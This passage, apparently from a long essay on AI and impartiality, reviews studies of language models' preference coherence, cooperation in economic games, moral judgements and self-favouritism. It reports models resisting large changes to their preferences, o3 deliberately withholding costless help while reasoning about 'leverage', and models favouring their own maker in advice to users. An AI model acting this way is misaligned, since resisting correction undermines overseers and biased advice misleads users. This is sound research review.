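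They then calculated the correlation between the severity of the reversals and the utility a model gave to them, which they call the corrigibility score. A strongly negative score means that a model dislikes large changes to its preferences more than small ones. These scores fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −64.0% in both versions of the paper.

The trend gives some support to the stronger version of premise 2 that Bostrom's argument suggests, on which greater capability reduces revisability. But better comprehension of the descriptions would produce the same trend. A model that doesn't understand them will rate mild and severe reversals much the same, so its score will be near zero. A model that does understand them will treat a severe reversal, such as preferring asteroid impacts to kayaks, as a sign that something is badly wrong with the being, and will rate it differently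 from a mild one.

The descriptions also omit why the preferences changed. An agent can be willing to revise its ends without welcoming every change to them. Someone who would listen to a good argument about her career might be horrified by the idea of a stranger rewriting her ambitions overnight. To test revisability, researchers would have to compare reversals prompted by sound criticism with those that aren't.

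The researchers say their results do not indicate that existing models actively resist changes to their values. They found it fairly easy to change one model's preferences. They sampled profiles from US census data, had a language model play six citizens for each question, and trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to match the citizens' votes. Llama's agreement with the citizens' majority choice on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In the preprint, the figures were 41.7% and 79.6%.

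The training only slightly reduced how often the model named its highest-utility option in reply to open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The rate fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Among the largest models, it exceeded 60%. This suggests that the utilities have some connection to what models say outside the forced choices. Critics of the preprint pointed out, however, that the rate still measures what models say they would do rather than what they do.

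### Scatter in wrong answers

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured coherence differently. They wanted to know whether AI systems that fail will do so by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. For example, suppose the right answer is 100, and a model that gives two answers gives each half the time.

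| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 or 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 or 120 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 99 or 105 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 69% |

The last model is much more accurate than the one above it, and its answers scatter much less. Its error-incoherence is still higher because its bias is smaller by an even larger factor. A model that becomes "more incoherent" in this sense may therefore be getting more reliable.

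For multiple-choice questions, the researchers use a similar formula based on the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives each option. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 80% on half its attempts and 20% on the rest. Its average answer gives each option 50%. The total error is 0.92, of which bias accounts for 0.69 and variance for 0.22, so the error-incoherence is about 24%.

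The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. For open-ended safety questions, which have no single right answer, the researchers measured how much the meaning of the answers varied and found the same pattern. When repeatedly asked the same question about its own disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

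Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each task into those longer and shorter than the task's median. The longer attempts had more incoherent errors, although average accuracy was similar in the two groups. Length therefore predicts incoherence even when the question stays the same. But this doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model that starts badly may both reason longer and give more varied answers.

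By contrast, when the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, performance improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that larger budgets let models go back and correct mistakes.

Averaging several attempts helped more. When o4-mini answered science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 100, averaging four attempts reduces variance to 25 and error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. But an agent often can't make several attempts in the real world, because actions such as emailing a customer take effect the first time.

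### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The researchers compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, which have similar designs. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose, though the researchers call this last trend noisy.

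As models got larger, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions than on the easy ones. Variance therefore made up a growing share of the remaining error.

A simpler experiment showed this result more clearly. The researchers trained models of various sizes to copy the steps of a program that descends towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, then let each model choose its own steps. Larger models ended up closer to the target on average, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this as evidence that larger models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily over a long series of steps.

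This makes it harder to assume that scale alone produces steady pursuit of a goal. However, the training rewarded each model only for copying individual steps, not for reaching the bottom. Premise 1 concerns pressure to succeed at tasks, and training that scored the final position might have penalised wandering more.

Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI systems on complex tasks will often look like industrial accidents, with consistent pursuit of an unintended goal less likely. Their measurements support this for the kinds of tasks they tested, where they believe the training objective was close to the intended one. They warn that if developers specify the objective badly, consistent errors (bias) could come to dominate as models improve. Inconsistent failures also don't show that an agent lacks a stable goal, since a chess player who always wants to win may lose each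 game in a different way.

### Why the two studies need not conflict

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models are more coherent, while Hägele and colleagues found that they are sometimes less coherent. The two groups measured different things. Mazeika's group studied which outcomes a model prefers, and Hägele's group studied how much of a model's error comes from variation among its answers. A model could always prefer a cure for cancer to a new kayak and still give five different wrong answers to a hard question about cell biology.

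The studies also differ in how they treat randomness. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question 20 times to find a model's usual preference and used a utility model that allows for occasional departures from it, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured those departures. The first study also required one-letter answers, while the second found the most variation after long reasoning and many actions.

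Small departures from a preference ranking add up over a long task, as the students' slips did in repeated games. Suppose an agent has a perfectly transitive ranking and chooses its preferred option 90% of the time. If a task has 20 steps and the departures are independent, the agent follows its ranking at every step only about 12% of the time. It would look almost perfectly coherent on a forced-choice test, but someone watching it work might reasonably call it incoherent. It will do much better if it can notice and undo its departures.

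The two groups' broader conclusions are harder to reconcile. Mazeika and colleagues think that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions, while Hägele and colleagues doubt that making models larger turns them into steady optimisers. An experiment could test this by measuring a model's preferences and then giving it a long task in which it could act on them. It would need recent models, because the strongest in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024 and the largest Qwen3 model in the other study was small even at its release.

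The two studies' support for premise 1 depends on the norm. There is fairly good evidence that more capable models have more transitive preferences, at least when they answer short questions. There is weaker evidence that they are steadier over a long task, where performance depends most directly on coherence. For example, a model may have the same goal in two attempts to repair a program but fail in one because it edits the wrong file.

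## How language models behave in games that set self-interest against the group

A model can have coherent preferences whether it cares about others or only about itself. Premise 2 holds that training for capability doesn't select for impartiality. Social dilemmas test this more directly, because the model has to give up points for others to gain. Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models, which are better at mathematics and planning, mostly cooperate less in these games than older models do. That finding goes further than premise 2, which doesn't claim that training for capability makes models less impartial.

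### Reasoning in one-shot games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had eight models play several economic games, 100 times each. The public goods game is the four-player game that Bouwmeester and colleagues ran in 21 laboratories, except that each player contributes all 100 of her points or none. A contributor gets back only 50 points, and the other three players get 50 each.

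In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other player, who then receives 200. These are the payoffs from Ann and Bob's game multiplied by 100. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has no points and no say in the decision.

The researchers compared each developer's ordinary model with its reasoning counterpart.

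| Model | Public goods game: contributed | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Dictator game: average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 50% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20 | 16 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 96 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 3 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | 100 | 41% |
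| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93 | 96 | 32% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 of 100 public goods games when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, contributed in only 23. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it uses one model with its thinking mode off and on. GPT-4o and o1 may differ in much of their training, so we can't attribute the whole gap between them to reasoning.

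To isolate the effect of reasoning, Li and Shirado ran another experiment in which they had a single model, GPT-4o, write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game. Its contribution rate fell from 96% with one step to 33% with fifteen, and most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. In a separate test, asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and respond again cut contributions by more than half.

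These experiments don't change the model's training, so they are better evidence that reasoning itself changes the choice. One sample chain suggests how it might do so. GPT-4o clarified the objective, analysed each option, compared the outcomes, and finished with a step to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although self-interest was not mentioned in the instructions.

The researchers compare this with the idea that people are generous by impulse and selfish on reflection, which the 21-laboratory replication did not support.

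The labeling of the options could have inflated GPT-4o's apparent generosity, but it probably isn't the main explanation. Option A was always the cooperative choice, and Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o tends to answer "A" when it is indifferent. However, GPT-4o also gave away half its points in the dictator game, which has no lettered options, and it chose A only 13 times in 100 when A meant paying to punish a partner who had failed to share.

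Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. Groups of only GPT-4o gained an average of 3,932 points out of a possible 4,000, and groups of only o1 gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by relying on GPT-4o's contributions. But as the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, the share of players contributing fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

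GPT-4o understandably pulled back from contributing, but an impartial agent would have had no reason to. Contributing always lowered GPT-4o's own score by 50 points and raised the other three players' combined score by 150, whatever they had done in the previous round. Its behaviour looks more like that of the people in trust games who reward generosity and punish stinginess.

### A repeated game with the option to punish

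In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a longer game in which players could enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy first chose between two groups, one that allowed members to reward and punish each other and one that didn't. It then got 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally among the group's members.

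If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that contributes a token gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for a net loss of about 0.77. The other six gain about 1.37 between them. Each agent also got another 20 tokens each round. In the group that allowed it, an agent could spend one of these to give another agent a token or to take three away. If nobody punishes, an agent earns 52 tokens a round when everyone contributes everything and 40 when nobody contributes.

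The researchers counted a choice as free-riding if the agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding choices | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
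| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

None of the four older-style models ever free-rode, while o1-mini did so in 69% of its choices. But more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens when it reasoned with more effort, and at medium effort it never free-rode. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort may not be typical, because those models were expensive and each figure comes from a single run.

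The extra contributions didn't make o3-mini's groups richer. At high reasoning effort, the agents contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens each per round if nobody had punished. They actually earned an average of 37, less than they would have earned by contributing nothing. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment must have destroyed the difference.

The cooperative models rarely appealed to fairness. When the researchers had GPT-4o classify the reasons that agents gave for their contributions, it found arguments for fostering cooperation in 91.5% of the cooperative models' explanations, appeals to maximising payoffs in 84.5%, and moral considerations in only 1%. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B explained that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". Contributing everything does maximise the project's earnings,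 but it doesn't follow that it maximises Llama's own payoff, because an agent loses most of each token it contributes. Llama also said that a big contribution might earn it rewards from others, which is a sound selfish reason. Some of the older models' cooperation may still have come from misunderstanding the game, as it did for some people in the experiments on fast and slow giving.

### Models with orders to maximise their own points

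The newest models in both studies date from early 2025. CoopEval, the benchmark from Tewolde and colleagues, tested five more recent ones: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. It also included GPT-4o for comparison. The models played four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game.

All five recent models almost always defected when they played a game only once, and the two that were not reasoning models did so as consistently as the others. The researchers suspect that developers now train all their models on text produced by earlier reasoning models, which would blur the distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode about 80% of the time.

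The researchers then added rules that can make cooperation serve a player's own interest. They scored results on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 with no extra rules, 0.80 when they could sign contracts that attached payments to particular moves, and 0.70 when they could let a mediator move for them. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, they averaged 0.59.

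Cooperation was much weaker when players changed partners every round and could see only records of past play. Average cooperation was 0.32 when they saw their partner's record and 0.23 when they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners. Models even cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, which is the opposite of what a model that understood reputation well would do.

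The models' stated reasons for cooperating were mostly selfish. Their own payoffs and the stability of the arrangement came up far more often than the good of the group, as game theory would predict for self-interested players.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to whichever model earned the most for itself. Without extra rules, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02, leaving almost no cooperation. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, which made cooperating in each model's own interest, the average rose to at least 0.99, or nearly full cooperation.

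But the one-shot results are weak evidence of what these models would do by default, because each model's prompt included the instruction "Your objective is to maximize your total points". In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a model can obey that instruction only by defecting. A model that put a lot of weight on its partner's payoff, but more on following instructions, would also have defected. The researchers included the instruction because they wanted to know which rules would lead selfish agents to cooperate.

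GPT-4o's cooperation under this order isn't good evidence of kindness either. In some cases it worked out that one move was better for it whatever the others did, then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

### Three explanations for defection

Defection shows a lack of impartiality only if the model defects because it gives little weight to other players' interests. The model might instead have recognised a standard exercise from game theory and given the textbook answer, as a student would in an exam, or it might be doing what the prompt asked.

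Plain obedience is a less likely explanation for the results of the two earlier studies, because neither study's prompt gave the model a goal. Li and Shirado described the choices and payoffs and told the model that everything else, including which strategies were preferable, was uncertain, yet reasoning models mostly defected.

The prompt Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used is not entirely neutral. They call the exercise a "public goods game", a name that appears in thousands of papers explaining why rational players contribute nothing. They also ask the model to "reason deeply about the best strategy". The record of past rounds includes the agent's rank among the players, from which a model could reasonably infer that it was supposed to win.

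To test the effect of the wording, the researchers rewrote the game as a "community project" in which members make investments. This reduced o1-mini's free-riding from 69% to 46% of choices and left Llama's almost unchanged. They conclude that wording isn't the main cause, since o1-mini remained much less cooperative than Llama. But a drop of a third is substantial, even if it comes from a single run. It is also hard to interpret because, besides hiding the name of the game, the researchers told agents that their success depended on how well the group collaborated, and asked them to think about what was best for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success".

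A model can recognise a game even when its usual wording is removed. Tewolde and colleagues labelled the two moves A0 and A1 and didn't mention prisoners, but Gemini 3 Flash still identified the game from its payoffs, writing, "This is a classic Prisoner's Dilemma."

Another test on o1-mini raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5. In a group of seven, each contributed token would then bring the other six about 2.1 tokens instead of 1.4, and the contributor would lose less. An agent that gave others even moderate weight should have contributed more, but o1-mini's free-riding rose to 90.5%. In the standard analysis, a self-interested player should contribute nothing at either multiplier, so the result is consistent with both a textbook answer and selfishness. It too comes from one run.

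Some of Li and Shirado's results are difficult to explain by selfishness alone. DeepSeek-V3 gave away 49% of its points in the dictator game, where the partner gained exactly what the model gave up. But it cooperated in just 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, where giving up 100 points would have brought the partner 200. If the even split reflected concern for the partner, the model should have given more readily when the gift doubled. It may have predicted that the partner would keep their own points and leave it with nothing. The model could also have treated the prisoner's dilemma as a problem with a known solution and the dictator game as a question about sharing.

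DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in the public goods game. Yet in all 100 trials where it saw one player take points from another, it gave up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the offender. An agent interested only in its own score would have kept the 6 points, unless it hoped for some later benefit.

Two changes to an experiment would separate the three explanations.

| Why the model defects | Nobody tells it to maximise its own points | Same instruction and payoffs, but an unfamiliar story |
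|---|---|---|
| It gives others little weight | still defects | still defects |
| It supplies the textbook answer | still defects | cooperates more |
| It obeys the instruction | cooperates more | still defects |

Researchers would need to make both changes to the same model, since the explanations can be true at the same time. The story would also have to avoid words such as "community", which encourage cooperation whether or not the model recognises the game. For example, the model could manage a farm's irrigation, where each litre it leaves in the canal slightly reduces its own harvest but increases the neighbours' harvest by more. Researchers could vary how much the neighbours gained to estimate the weight the model gave them. A model that weighs everyone's crops equally would leave the water whenever the neighbours gain more than it loses.

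### Results on later models

Studies from 2026 don't include this experiment, but they narrow the possibilities. The largest, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 25 models and 38 games, most of them repeated, and randomises the labels of the options. The models scored similarly on coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

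The company that developed a model was a better predictor of how much the model cooperated than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated close to 70% of the time, and its two cheaper ones close to 40%.

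These figures count against the idea that capability makes models uncooperative. They fit premise 2 quite well, because models that had become similar in strategic skill still differed widely in cooperation, and their cooperation varied with the company that trained them. The figures don't show which part of the companies' training was responsible.

The game had a known length of ten rounds, so a selfish model had no reason to cooperate in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 began at almost 100% and still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people. This is some of the better evidence that a capable model will give up points for a partner when it has nothing to gain. Affonso notes that Claude's reasoning mentioned fairness even in the final round, but says the model may not have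 worked out that the last round was different.

The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash should make us cautious about treating any of these rates as a stable trait of a model. It cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas, but Affonso found that it cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in any round, including the first. Li and Shirado's prompt described cooperating as giving points to a partner and always made it Option A, while Affonso's sample prompt lists the payoffs of two options with arbitrary letters. The payoffs also differed. Whichever difference was responsible, the presentation of the game seems to have affected this model's choices more than any settled concern for its partner did.

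In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. All except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar its partner was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating by about 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never above that.

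Many models treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice. If a model with Ann's payoffs sees a score of 80% and assumes that a partner who doesn't match it will defect, it expects 1.6 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. This reasoning is selfish, and whether it is sound is controversial, since the model's choice doesn't cause the partner's. Kundu and colleagues report that models commonly appealed to their own payoff at every level of similarity, but rarely to the good of both players.

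Other recent work confirms that models respond to what their partners do. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated populations of agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Gemini models. Cooperation had the advantage in 10 of 12 model-prompt combinations. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the partner's strategy had a very large effect on how often Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated, but the partner's emotional displays had no significant effect.

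The second study also included a check, the harmony game, in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The reasoning models cooperated every time, so they don't just prefer whichever option looks uncooperative. The non-reasoning models made mistakes even in this game, which adds to the suspicion that some of the cooperation in older models came from misunderstanding the payoffs. If so, losing that cooperation didn't make the models less fair.

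Misplaced selfishness would be easiest to see when an agent loses nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested models on tasks of this kind. OpenAI's o3 still deliberately withheld help, and its private reasoning across the runs contained 373 terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position". Both o3 and GPT-5-mini began to write about trades and prices, although the tasks involved no market. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever withheld anything on purpose and did badly because it lacked competence, so a low teamwork score doesn't by itself show that a model is selfish.

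The textbook analysis of the prisoner's dilemma can't explain o3's behaviour, because o3 loses nothing by helping. But o3 may have misclassified the task as another familiar exercise, a negotiation, in which people hold things back to get a better deal.

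## Whether language models' impartial judgements grow with capability and guide their choices

A model may cooperate in a game because it is fair, obedient or confused about the payoffs. Researchers can reduce this doubt by asking models about morality directly. If premise 2 is true, models should not give more impartial answers just because they are more capable. If premise 3 is true, any impartiality in their answers should come from the human writing and ratings they learned from.

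### Larger models that agreed less

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 15 models from 2023 and 2024. They worded the instructions in six ways, sometimes reversing the scale so that 7 meant strong disagreement, and gave each model every statement ten times per wording. They compared the models' answers with those of 282 members of the public, who averaged 3.65 out of 7 on impartial beneficence.

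Most models agreed with the impartial statements more than people did, and the smallest models often agreed most. Google's Gemma 7B averaged 6.14, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4 averaged 3.64. Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku averaged 4.43, and Claude 3 Opus, its largest model at the time, averaged 3.13.

The researchers also had GPT-4 write new statements in the same style and kept 90 after three experts in utilitarianism reviewed them. The averages for two families of models on both sets are below ("B" means billions of parameters).

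| Model | Impartial beneficence, original | Instrumental harm, original | Impartial beneficence, new | Instrumental harm, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | 2.69 | 4.97 | 2.67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 | 4.48 | 1.73 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 | 4.99 | 4.13 |
| Yi 34B | 4.63 | 2.80 | 4.37 | 2.67 |

Small models may tend to agree with whatever they read. Reversing the scale doesn't rule this out, because a model that always agrees will pick whichever number means "agree".

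The small models' scores for instrumental harm count partly against this explanation. Gemma 7B averaged 2.42 on those statements, so it wasn't agreeing with everything. But Yi 6B averaged 3.72, higher than the public's 3.31, and Llama 3 8B answered so inconsistently that Marraffini and colleagues treated its average as uninformative. A small model might also agree with statements that sound kind and reject those that mention torture, without following a principle in either case.

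We can remove a uniform tendency to agree by subtracting each model's harm average from its beneficence average. On the original statements, the difference falls from 2.80 to 1.99 between the smaller and larger Llama models, but rises from 1.65 to 1.83 between the Yi models. On the new statements, it rises from 2.30 to 2.75 for Llama and from 0.86 to 1.70 for Yi. A weaker tendency to agree could therefore explain much of the decline in these families. The subtraction is a rough correction, since larger models may also have learned to reject harm more firmly. A weaker tendency to agree can't explain the Claude results, because Opus agreed less than Haiku about beneficence but more about harm (2.97 against 2.12).

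A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean less impartiality, because some of the statements require great sacrifices. So the study gives no good evidence that scale made models more impartial, and only weak evidence that it made them less so. None of the 15 was a reasoning model, and companies have since replaced nearly all of them.

### Newer models

Later studies have used more capable models, though mostly with other tests. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, checked an earlier finding that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to two dilemmas. In one, the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to recommend this mainly because the question "Should I…?" triggered safety refusals. When Himmelreich asked four OpenAI models whether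 diverting the trolley was morally permissible, all tended to say it was, whether or not they were reasoning models.

In the footbridge version, where saving the five requires pushing a man to his death, the reasoning models did tend to give more utilitarian answers, although they often refused to answer or rejected pushing him. Neither dilemma tests impartiality well, because both concern instrumental harm and none of the six people has a special connection to the person deciding.

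Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave the Oxford scale to six newer models, including GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models. Each model answered alone and then after discussing the statements with copies of itself. The researchers report that discussion increased agreement with impartial beneficence overall, but most of their estimates for individual models have the opposite sign, so the direction is unclear. The size of the shift is clearer, with Llama 3.3's answers changing a lot and Qwen3's hardly at all. If a model holds a principle firmly, discussing it with copies of itself shouldn't change its answers much.

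*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) offers a more direct test, varying how close the witness to a crime is to the culprit. In its 1,296 questions, the culprit is a stranger, a colleague, a close friend or a family member, and the crime ranges from minor to critical. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

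The models nearly always said that reporting was right, with a median rate above 90% for every model. They predicted that people would report much less often when the culprit was a friend or relative. When o3-mini considered a burglary by the witness's best friend, it answered that reporting was right but that loyalty would stop many people. When asked what they themselves would do, the models gave answers closer to what they thought right than to what they expected of people. They still favoured reporting somewhat less as the relationship became closer, so they weren't perfectly impartial.

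*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) similarly reports that people's judgements shift a lot when a relationship creates obligations of care or loyalty, while many models' judgements shift less or inconsistently. Some high-performing models do consider loyalty when it comes with a clear duty of care, such as helping a sibling through rehabilitation.

In cases like these, many models state a more impartial standard than people do. This is compatible with premise 3, even though the models learned from people. Human writing contains both the principle that the law applies to everyone and many stories of people protecting their relatives, and the models can reproduce either, depending on the question. Training on ratings and written principles probably taught them to present the impartial principle as their own view.

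### Resembling people and being impartial

The largest study of scale and moral judgement, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), measures how closely models' judgements resemble people's. It uses dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world made 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Some were the same model with its thinking mode on or off.

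The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the characters' ages, their social status and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto estimated how much each factor changed the chance that a model would spare a character. An effect of 0.5 for age means that the model is 50 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an elderly one. He then measured the Euclidean distance between a model's nine effects and the nine human ones.

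The distance D fell with model size S roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times larger was therefore about 21% closer to people (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79), and a thousandfold increase in size would halve the distance. Size accounted for about half the variation between models. Reasoning models were closer to people than other models of the same size, especially among small models. Release date made no further difference, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study could easily have missed a gradual change.

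However, the human choices are themselves partial. In the figures that *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) used for an earlier comparison, the human effects were about 0.5 in favour of the young, 0.3 in favour of people with high status and 0.2 in favour of the physically fit. Someone could defend the preference for the young on the grounds that they have more years to lose, but sparing an executive before a homeless person is much harder to defend.

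Suppose a model matches people on the other six factors but ignores age, status and fitness. Its distance from human preferences is √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.62, while a model that copies every human preference has a distance of 0. On this measure, the second model has better moral judgement, although the first treats people more equally. Late versions of GPT-3.5 had an age effect close to 0, which this measure counts as a departure from human preferences.

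A large distance doesn't indicate impartiality either. Claude 3 Opus and two other Claude models favoured people with low status by about 0.3 and unfit people by about 0.5, so they were partial in the opposite direction. Researchers could test whether impartiality grows with scale by using the same data to check whether the effects of status, fitness and gender are closer to zero in larger models.

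The trend does fit premise 3. A larger model represents its training text more accurately, including the preferences people express in it, so we would expect its moral choices to become more like people's. It would learn to favour high-status pedestrians the same way it learned to favour saving more lives.

### Preference for an assigned self

The questions so far did not involve the models themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested whether models favour themselves. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, with a list of good and bad words, and asked it to write one of the names beside each word. A model with no preference would match its own name with good words and the other model's name with bad ones about half the time.

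On its public website, GPT-4o favoured itself in 90% of its answers when the rival was Claude and 98% when the rival was Gemini. Through OpenAI's programming interface, which omits the website's hidden instructions, the figures were 51% and 53%. The researchers suspected that the model could no longer identify itself. When they added a line telling it that it was ChatGPT, the preference returned, at 91% and 94%. When they told it that it was Claude or Gemini instead, it favoured that model in more than 99% of its answers.

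Other models showed similar patterns, with some exceptions. When told that it was ChatGPT, Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant preference for either name. GPT-4o associated Google's chief executive with good words more than OpenAI's, even when it had the ChatGPT identity. But the effect also appeared with an invented identity. Models told they were "Kingo", which doesn't exist, favoured Kingo and the imaginary company that had made it.

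Lehr and colleagues then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for practical advice, such as a rating of a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the model gave a higher rating to the option that fitted its assigned identity. Most differences were less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced the differences.

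A model protecting its own interests wouldn't switch which name it favours because of one line in a prompt. A simpler explanation is that people usually write favourably about whatever they call "me", and the models learned to continue that pattern for any name they are given. The researchers doubt that the models were only acting out a role, because the instruction to be neutral should then have changed the role. They also found that models linked "me" with good words even without an assigned identity. But both results are compatible with a pattern learned from text. People who intend to be fair often favour themselves too, and their writing presumably shows it.

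If this explanation is right, models learn both partiality and impartiality from human writing, so knowing where their norms came from isn't enough to predict which ones will shape a particular answer. Here, a single line about identity had more influence than an explicit request for neutrality.

### Favouring one's maker unprompted

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models for partiality in their answers to ordinary requests. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. A lower probability makes the investment look safer. The researchers varied only the company's name, using six companies, and collected 1,000 answers for each company and each of three wordings.

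| Model | Probability for its own maker compared with other companies |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.5 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 points lower |
| GPT-5.4 | no bias found |
| GPT-5.5 | no bias found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 1.2 points higher |

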